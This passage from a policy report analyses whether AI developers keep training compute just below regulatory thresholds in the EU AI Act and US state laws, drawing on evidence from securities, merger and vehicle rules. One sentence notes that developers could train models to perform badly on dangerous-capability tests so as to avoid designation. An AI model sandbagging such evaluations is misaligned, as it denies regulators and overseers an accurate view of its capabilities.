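European law should eventually produce better data, though not on models just below the threshold. Providers already have to notify the European Commission of models over 10^25 operations. The Act (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A developer that stops at 9.8 × 10^24 operations has nothing to notify, so even a complete list would leave out any models clustered just below the threshold. At best, researchers could use the list to look for a gap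 just above 10^25, and they would need each model's compute as well as its name.

Providers have been slow to meet another European disclosure duty, publishing summaries of their training content. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published theirs, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent separate requests, on safety and security, to developers it has not named. Because companies can be fined for false answers, the Commission could probably obtain much more reliable compute figures than outsiders have, though it might not be free to publish them.

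### How researchers estimate undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods. The preferred one is to count operations from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, using the rule of thumb for dense models or a version of it for other designs. If a developer has not published those numbers, Epoch AI tries to work from the hardware:

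training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For example, OpenAI reported training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days. The chips could perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%, which gives 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

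Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed. A run estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations with 30% utilisation would come to 1.5 × 10^25 with 50%, so a researcher who knew everything except the utilisation could not tell which side of the European threshold the model was on. The training time is often uncertain too. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* shows that the estimate for Grok-3 started from a cluster of 100,000 chips and the time xAI spent training on it.

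When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate the compute of the model in question from its score. Epoch AI reports that, in a check on models with known compute, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

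Estimating a model's training compute from its scores could hide bunching. If a developer stays below a threshold by training more efficiently, its model will score well for the compute it used. The estimate will then be too high and may place the model above the threshold.

Epoch AI's database records compute for fine-tuning separately from the main total, but the American state laws add the two together. A model accurately listed at 9.5 × 10^25 could therefore be over 10^26 under those laws.

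### A worked example with 40 models

Suppose that, without any law, 40 models would spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, or 20 models per order of magnitude (factor of ten). A researcher counts the models in a window just below the European threshold, from 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25. The window covers a tenth of an order of magnitude, so it should hold 2 models.

The window will sometimes hold more models than expected just by luck. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the window will hold five or more models 5.3% of the time and six or more 1.7% of the time. A researcher who wants less than a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore need to find at least six.

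Suppose the law takes effect and every developer that wanted to exceed the threshold by up to 35% moves to just below it. That range above the threshold would have held 2.6 models on average, so the window below it now holds an average of 4.6. Even with perfect data, the researcher would find six or more models in the window only 31% of the time. If every developer planning a model of up to twice the threshold moved below it, as the cost estimates for 10^25 suggested they might, an average of six models would move and the window would hold eight. The researcher would then find six or more 81% of the time.

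These chances assume exact figures. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, only about 13% of the models truly at the line will appear in the window, and the rest will appear further below the line or above it. The table shows how estimation errors affect the stronger of the two responses, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

| | No response | Response, exact figures | Response, estimates off by a factor of two |
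|---|---|---|---|
| Models expected in the window below the line | 2 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Chance of finding six or more there | 1.7% | 81% | 2.3% |
| Models expected between the line and twice the line | 6 | 0 | 5.8 |

The cluster almost disappears because the same errors would have put some of those six models in the window even if their developers had not responded. The errors also fill the gap above the threshold with models that are actually below it or much further above it. A wider window helps only a little. If the window reached down to half the threshold, the researcher would still need more than 2,500 models between 10^24 and 10^26 for the expected surplus to be twice the normal random variation, and would have to know the counterfactual distribution exactly.

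A typical error of a factor of two is realistic. Epoch AI labels its most reliable estimates "Confident" and says that 90% of them should be within a factor of three of the truth, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Figures published by developers carry the same label but are probably much more accurate. For "Likely" estimates, the range is a factor of ten, and only about 7% of models at the line would appear in the window. For "Speculative" estimates, the range is a factor of 31, and the share falls to 4%.

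Garicano and colleagues also showed that measurement error can hide bunching when they plotted the distribution of firm sizes predicted by their model of French firms. With a typical error of about 16%, the spike at 49 employees and the valley above it were visible. With an error of about 65%, the regulation's effect was almost impossible to see by eye. An error of a factor of two is larger still, and a researcher studying AI models would also have to deal with random variation, which was absent from their theoretical curve.

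The illustration also makes detection look easier than it would be, because it assumes the researcher knows how many models the window would hold without the law. If the right number were 3 instead of 2, six or more models would turn up by chance 8% of the time. Researchers may also be tempted to try several windows and thresholds, which makes a false positive more likely. Someone who checked five separate windows, each expected to hold 2 models, would find at least five models in one or more of them by chance about 24% of the time.

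### What the known models show

Six models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were just above 10^25 operations, but the list starts at that threshold, so it can't show whether more were just below. Besides Qwen-2.5 72B and Movie Gen, Epoch AI names two others slightly under the threshold, Meta's Llama-3 70B and Yi Lightning from the Chinese developer 01.AI. All of these models came out before the European duties began.

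Two of the six models just above the line might belong below it. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 operations for Inflection-2, but the unrounded figure could be on either side of the line. The company said only that the next version, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 operations, which is inside the window in the worked example. But Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, because it performed better, and recorded 1.0 × 10^25. The window is expected to hold only 2 models, so moving one changes the result considerably.

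The mid-2025 list had even fewer numerical estimates near the American threshold of 10^26. None fell between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, so no cluster was visible just below the threshold. However, eight models on the list, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had no numerical estimate, and the state laws did not yet apply.

There also seems to be no documented case of a developer saying it chose a model's compute to stay below a legal threshold. Epoch AI's notes on the models in its list don't mention one, and Cohere, which warned that developers might do this, gave no example. The lack of such statements is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company that did this would have little to gain from announcing it, and no law requires it to explain why it trained a smaller model.

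### Other reasons for a smaller training run

A developer may keep a model below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with other size-based laws, such as American banking rules that depend on how much capital a bank holds. Such rules distort some decisions, but companies generally still want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost, so a developer that can get the same result with less of it will do so whatever the law says. In Ball's view, a threshold adds to this already strong incentive. He noted that Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

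Ball's argument weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. The wish to save money applies at every model size, so it would shift the whole distribution down without creating a cluster just below 10^25. A sharp, well-measured cluster there would therefore still be evidence that the law had an effect, but a single model below the line or a general slowdown in compute growth would not. Because the data are too noisy to reveal a cluster, observers are likely to rely on these weaker kinds of evidence.

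Someone could misread GPT-5 as evidence of bunching. OpenAI released it in August 2025, only weeks before California enacted SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-5 was probably below the threshold.

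Epoch AI explains the smaller run without mentioning regulation. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages of training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

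OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks pressure from rivals left it too little time for the extra experiments and post-training data this would have required. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI was not short of money for compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

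The size of the reduction also suggests that the threshold didn't cause it. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier versions, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer. That is ten times the American threshold, and a developer that wanted a model that large would have given up far too much by staying below the threshold just to avoid the duties.

### What would settle the matter

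Audited compute figures would help most in detecting clustering. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers submit an auditable report that itemises the compute used for each activity and justifies every estimate and exemption. They use DeepSeek-V3 to show why a single total is not enough. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model used to improve V3. The reports would reveal a cluster only if they covered models below the threshold as well as above it.

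With exact compute figures, a study could become practical within a few years. Suppose the worked example had 100 models instead of 40, half of them above 10^25. If developers did not respond to the threshold, the expected number of models in the window below it would be 5, and 10 or more would occur by chance only 3% of the time. If every developer with a model up to 35% over the threshold moved below it, the window would hold at least 10 models about 71% of the time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028, roughly 50 of them released after the European duties began.

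The Commission may already be able to observe some responses to the threshold, because providers can give the notices that Steptoe describes before training ends. If a provider gave notice of a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and later reported finishing at 9.8 × 10^24, the two figures would show a late cut without a counterfactual distribution. The Commission still would not know why the provider cut the run, since training runs also end early for technical reasons. It would also miss developers that planned from the start to stay below the threshold, because they would never send the first notice.

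A change in the threshold would provide another test. When Japan revised its weight steps, the clusters of cars moved to the new ones. Similarly, if developers are keeping models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, raising it should lead them to train models above that level. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

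Developers train larger models every year, so simply counting models before and after a threshold is raised would prove little. Following the same developers over time would be better. If one had tripled its compute with each model, stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and resumed its growth as soon as the threshold rose, that would suggest the threshold had influenced its decisions. If several did the same, and developers showed no similar pause at sizes where no rule applied, the pattern would be hard to explain by anything except the law.

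Developers outside the law's reach could serve as a comparison group. If models on the European market clustered below 10^25 and models not offered there did not, shared costs and technical progress could not explain the difference. Chinese developers that sell only at home are the obvious candidates. But Ball points out that American-led export controls leave most Chinese companies short of computing power, which gives them a separate reason to train smaller models.

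The American laws allow a closer comparison, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue take on the full set of duties at 10^26 operations. If compliance costs cause bunching, it should be much stronger among these larger developers than among smaller ones, though few smaller developers are near 10^26 yet.

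## How the wording of a threshold changes the response

Any notch gives companies slightly above it a reason to get below it, however it is worded. But the wording affects how much that costs and whether a company can do it on paper alone. The best evidence comes from two US thresholds that apply to thousands of companies, one for mergers and one for listed companies.

### Compute or revenue

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that AI laws should base their thresholds on revenue instead of compute or training cost. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and stands to gain if they are exempt.

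Appenzeller and Perault's main objection to measuring development is that several companies may share the work on one model. One might do the pre-training, another the fine-tuning, and a third might train a small model on the output of a large one. They estimate that the last training run for one of DeepSeek's small models, built on Meta's Llama, cost under $1,000. Counting all the related research at both companies would bring the figure closer to $1 billion. They add that fixed technical thresholds become outdated. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, which two years later would have covered most commercial models.

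A company with high revenue, by contrast, has already sold something and can pay for lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault suggest that a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would still separate start-ups from large companies, and they object to a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado. The $500 million threshold in the three state laws is 100 times the Colorado figure and 1/200 of the Texas figure.

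The usual objection to a revenue test is that a well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it earns much. If a run of 10^26 operations now costs about $30 million, a start-up could pay for it from a single round of investment. Appenzeller and Perault themselves note that small developers attract large investments because training is so expensive. Under a revenue test alone, such a laboratory would have no duties until its revenue reached the threshold, however capable its model was. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since revenue indicates who can afford to comply, while compute is a rough guide to which models might be dangerous.

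Revenue thresholds probably produce less clustering than compute thresholds, because a company loses a lot by turning customers away but very little by trimming a training run by a few percent. Auditors and investors also check revenue, although the Spanish firms that reported just under €6 million show that companies sometimes understate it.

The response also depends on which compute counts. The American laws, unlike the European Act, don't mention synthetic data, so a developer could move some of the work into generating it. Casper and colleagues would count the training of any "teacher" model whose output a developer uses, but not open models it downloads for free. To stop developers from releasing a half-trained model and then treating it as a free resource, they suggest counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months. They would leave out work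 done only to reduce risks to society, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to skip it.

### When a company has to be small on only one day

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced the audits of internal controls that Ewens and his co-authors studied. Companies with a public float of at least $75 million had to comply from 2004. The regulator repeatedly postponed compliance for companies below that threshold, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the audits. A company's group depended on its float on a single day, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter.

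Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, examined how companies stayed below the threshold. They compared 806 companies below it with 485 above it that had a market value under $150 million, and checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law existed. After the law, the companies below the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares held by outsiders.

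They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter, just before the measurement date. These responses were weaker among companies further below the line. In a draft of the article, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether managers wanted to protect shareholders from the cost of the audit or protect their own control of the company.

The second-quarter pattern is good evidence that companies make temporary changes when a threshold is measured on a single date. The fall in investment is less certain, because Ewens and his co-authors found that companies near such thresholds borrowed instead of issuing shares but did not change their operations. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) had predicted the borrowing. A threshold based on the value of a company's shares makes new shares expensive relative to debt.

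Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the same threshold to measure how the rule affected companies that had to comply. He compared companies just above $75 million in 2004 with companies just below it. The comparison would mislead if some companies had moved below the threshold on purpose, so he used their float in 2002, before they could have reacted, to predict which side of the threshold they would fall on. He found that complying reduced the market value of small companies. According to Gao and colleagues, an earlier version of his study also found that audit fees at small complying companies doubled in the first year.

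Despite these costs, few companies seem to have moved. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the float that companies reported in their annual filings from 1993 to 2015. There was no cluster before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the fitted curve predicted. This excess implies that the marginal buncher cut its float by about $1.2 million, or 1.6%. Nearly all of the cluster came from 2003 to 2009. Dharmapala concludes that the burden may be smaller than companies claimed, but notes that a small cluster could also mean that reducing the float is expensive.

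Until December 2005, a company that had crossed into the regulator's stricter group could leave only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two consecutive years. Such a rule gives companies already above the line little reason to shrink, but raises the cost of crossing for the first time. The American compute triggers have a similar effect because a developer keeps its duties for a model that crossed, while the revenue test starts again every year.

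California's law uses revenue "in the preceding calendar year". A full year is harder to manipulate than a single day, but a company can still move a few sales from December to January. With a three-year average, moving sales would be less useful, because moving $2 million would reduce the average by only about $670,000. But averaging would delay coverage for fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue triples every year, its three-year average is only about $241 million when its annual revenue reaches $500 million. The average wouldn't pass $500 million until the following year, when annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. A five-year waiting period like the one in France's PACTE law would delay coverage even longer, until the same company had about $40 billion in annual revenue.

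### What happened when Congress raised the merger threshold

American companies that plan a large merger have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. In February 2001 Congress raised the threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million. The change did not affect which mergers were legal, but the authorities would no longer hear about many mergers in advance.

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with other mergers. He checked whether the gap between the two widened more among newly exempt deals than among deals that were always large enough to need notification. General changes in the economy, or in the appeal of buying a competitor, should have affected deals of both sizes.

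The table gives yearly averages from the article's *Online Appendix* (Wollmann, 2018). It leaves out 2001 itself.

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations, newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Notifications, deals never exempt | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations, deals never exempt | 286 | 250 |

Wollmann estimated that the change led to 324 extra mergers between competitors each year. The estimate fell to 235 when he left out deals above $150 million, and to 241 when he left out software companies. A plausible explanation is that notification had discouraged companies from attempting mergers that the authorities might block.

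Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the change increased mergers but doesn't accept that the extra ones were harmful. Wollmann's industry categories were much broader than the markets in which companies compete. Some companies may also have bought competitors simply because the legal costs had fallen. Wollmann acknowledges that he can't tell from his data whether the extra mergers did society more harm than good.

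The extra deals did not have to be close to $50 million, so a study of the cluster at the threshold would have missed most of them. Similarly, if the European Commission raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the more important response might come from developers whose models fall anywhere between the two figures, who could train the same models as before but stop testing them.

### A ban on avoidance, and silence below the line

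The merger rules also forbid companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. Wollmann thought this would discourage them from setting prices just below the threshold. He could not easily tell from his data whether it did, because buyers like round numbers. There were 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only five to ten in each of the neighbouring $100,000 intervals.

Since 2005 the threshold has followed the size of the economy, usually rising but sometimes falling, so it rarely lands on a round number. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. According to their 2021 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the cluster moved with the threshold each year. There was no cluster in the hotel and property industries, which are always exempt, or at the following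 year's threshold. This pattern suggests that some companies kept deals below the threshold despite the ban.

Deals in the cluster more often included later payments tied to the acquired company's performance, which give the buyer some discretion over the value it assigns to the deal. The acquired company's chief executive was also more likely to keep a job, which may help explain why sellers accepted lower prices. Most of these mergers probably still took place, and only their stated value changed.

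Companies below the threshold also became more secretive. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that after 2001 the number of deals with no published price rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. Lawyers had warned clients that an announcement could alert the authorities, which can still challenge a merger that is too small to require notification. AI developers just below a threshold have a similar reason not to publish their training compute, so a threshold could reduce public information about the models nearest to it.

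The choice of what to count also affects which mergers are reported. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions, which revealed more than 1,000 unreported ones. Many would have required notification if the threshold had included debt and deferred payments. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that thousands of other acquisitions went unreported because one test uses the book value of a company's assets. Accounting rules leave most intangible capital, such as software a company has developed itself, out of that value.

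### Counting a corporate group together

A developer could try to get below the revenue threshold by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The state laws prevent this by counting a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. There is also little evidence that companies split themselves up to avoid thresholds. The French researchers looked for extra subsidiaries among firms near 50 employees and found no sign of them.

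However, companies do exploit the definition of an affiliate. Shares held by affiliates don't count towards a company's public float. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Feng Gao of 716 companies with a market value between $75 million and $150 million. Those that expected higher compliance costs counted more of their shares as belonging to affiliates. The AI laws create the opposite incentive, because a developer reports less revenue if it counts fewer affiliates. The doubtful cases would be large investors that have some influence over a developer but may not control it.

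Companies can also use a contract instead of ownership. Nvidia did not buy the chip designer Groq but licensed its technology and agreed to hire its key employees, and the companies apparently did not notify the antitrust authorities. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), two American senators suggested in March 2026 that this might break the ban on avoidance, though this is only an accusation. Two AI companies could similarly share the training of a model under contract without becoming affiliates. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which would stop them from dividing the compute between them.

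### Requiring compute and revenue together

In the three states, a developer has the full duties only if it passes both tests, so it can avoid them by staying below either one. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and expects $505 million in revenue. If a run at the threshold costs $30 million, the earlier formula implies that cutting the run to 10^26 would leave the developer about $145,000 worse off. Refusing $5 million in sales would cost it $2.5 million if it keeps half of each dollar of sales. Moving those sales into January would cost about $40,000 in interest, at 10% a year, and would postpone the full duties for a year.

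The cheapest way to avoid the full duties therefore depends on how far the company is above each threshold. A company with $2 billion in revenue could only cut its compute, while one planning 10^27 operations could only adjust its revenue. If the full duties applied to any developer that exceeded either threshold, the company in the example would have to get below both. But the law would then also cover every large company that trains a small model.

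Casper and colleagues recommend that compute and development cost each act as an independent trigger. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. If a rule tests only one of these, a developer can choose the kind of data that keeps it low.

No study seems to have measured clustering under a joint test in AI law. The closest evidence comes from the Japanese car subsidy. Makers could qualify by adding weight, improving fuel economy or both, and they mostly did both. That fits the idea that companies look for the cheapest combination.

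Under a joint test of compute and cost, the effective compute threshold can also rise as computing gets cheaper, without new legislation. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute cost more than $100 million at prices when training began. In 2024, renting enough compute for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the effective threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10^26. At the current price of $30 million, it would be about 3.3 × 10^26.

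### Designating a model below the line

The European Commission can apply the duties to a model below 10^25 operations if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". A developer that stays below the threshold therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duties.

Suppose compliance costs a third as much as a training run at the threshold. The earlier formula implies that developers would then avoid runs of up to about 1.9 times the threshold. If a developer that stayed below the threshold still had a 50% chance of designation, it would expect to save only half as much but would still avoid runs of up to about 1.6 times the threshold. The range shrinks by less than a third because a developer slightly over the threshold loses little by making a smaller model.

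But the Commission is unlikely to choose models at random. A developer that redesigned its model to keep the same capabilities with less compute would be an obvious target, unlike one that accepted a weaker model. The power should therefore discourage redesigning a model more than accepting a weaker one.

To use this power, the Commission has to find models that developers did not have to report, and then judge what those models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that capability tests have no agreed standard and that developers could train models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer worried about designation might therefore manipulate test results instead of the compute figure. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission rejected Pornhub's low user count, but counting users is much simpler than judging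 a model's capabilities.

### Several small notches instead of one

Legislators can make duties begin in stages as models get larger. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 federal proposal, would have required registration and tests for models with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those with more. The three state laws use a simpler version of this, with lighter and heavier sets of duties.

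The example below compares a single notch of $3 million at 10^26 operations with three notches of $1 million each. It uses the same formula as before and a cost of $30 million per 10^26 operations.

| | Extra compliance cost | Developers hold back from runs of up to | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notch at 10^26 | $3 million | 1.48 × 10^26 | 32% |
| First of three, at 10^26 | $1 million | 1.27 × 10^26 | 21% |
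| Second, at 2 × 10^26 | $1 million | 2.38 × 10^26 | 16% |
| Third, at 4 × 10^26 | $1 million | 4.5 × 10^26 | 12% |

If developers' preferred sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a third more developers hold back under the three notches than under the single one. But each gives up less, and their combined loss is less than half as large. Researchers would also find three small clusters harder to detect than one large one.

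Japan's weight rules are consistent with this. Carmakers added less weight to each car after the government introduced narrower steps, though part of that result comes from the estimation method. A schedule with no steps, such as the American footprint standard, produces no clusters but can shift the whole distribution.

Duties can also begin at different times. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028 for every large developer, so the delay itself gives nobody a reason to stay small after that. Section 404's delays depended on company size. The regulator first postponed the duty for all companies, but for longer for those below $75 million. From March 2005 it gave further delays only to companies below that line, which rewarded them for having stayed there. Their share prices rose when the regulator announced that they would have more time.

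### When exempting small firms is worth the distortion

Compliance usually has a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that among companies that filed internal-control reports, those worth up to $75 million paid a median of 1.14% of their 2004 revenue in audit fees, while those worth more than $1 billion paid a median of 0.13%. If small firms also cause less harm, the rule may cost each of them more than the harm it prevents.

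Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow analyses this trade-off in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*. An exemption can be efficient even though some firms shrink to qualify for it. But exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, and the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong.

Suppose complying with a rule would cost a firm $3 million, while shrinking below the threshold would cost it $2 million in profit. The firm gains $1 million by shrinking. But if it then stops taking precautions and the expected harm to other people rises from $4 million to $6 million, society as a whole is $1 million worse off, so the incentive to shrink was too strong.

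If the smaller firm would instead cause only $2.5 million of harm, society would gain from the firm shrinking. Society would gain even if shrinking cost the firm $4 million in profit, but then the firm would not shrink, so the incentive would be too weak.

If a developer cuts a training run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just below 10^26, its model would probably be almost as capable, and so almost as dangerous, but the law's safeguards would no longer apply to it. The argument for exempting small developers is therefore stronger for those far below the threshold than for those that cut their runs to get under it.

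### The features compared

The table gives the likely effect of each feature on companies close to a threshold. Predictions with a weak evidence rating are based mainly on reasoning or on the illustrations above.

| Feature | Expected real response | Expected reporting response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as the measured quantity | Slightly smaller or redesigned models | Favourable choices about what to count | Moderate for similar thresholds, weak for AI |
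| Revenue as the measured quantity | Little lost growth | Some sales moved to the next year; little false reporting by audited companies | Moderate |
| Test on a single day | Mostly temporary changes | Bad news and low earnings timed for that day | Strong |
| Test over one calendar year | Little lost growth | Sales moved from December to January | Weak |
| Average or waiting period of several years | Less reason to hold back, but later coverage | Less reason to move sales | Weak |
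| Affiliates counted together | Little splitting; some contracts in place of ownership | Disputes over who counts as an affiliate | Moderate for reporting, weak for splitting |
| Compute and revenue both required | A change in whichever is cheaper | The same | Weak |
| Designation below the line | Less redesign; slightly less holding back | Poor results on capability tests | Weak |
| Ban on avoidance | Some deals or projects restructured | Stated values still cluster below the line | Moderate; companies cluster despite the ban |
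| Several small notches | More companies affected, each by less | Smaller adjustments at more lines | Moderate for cars, weak for AI |
| Higher threshold | Changes across the whole newly exempt range | Less public information from exempt companies | Strong for mergers, untested for AI |
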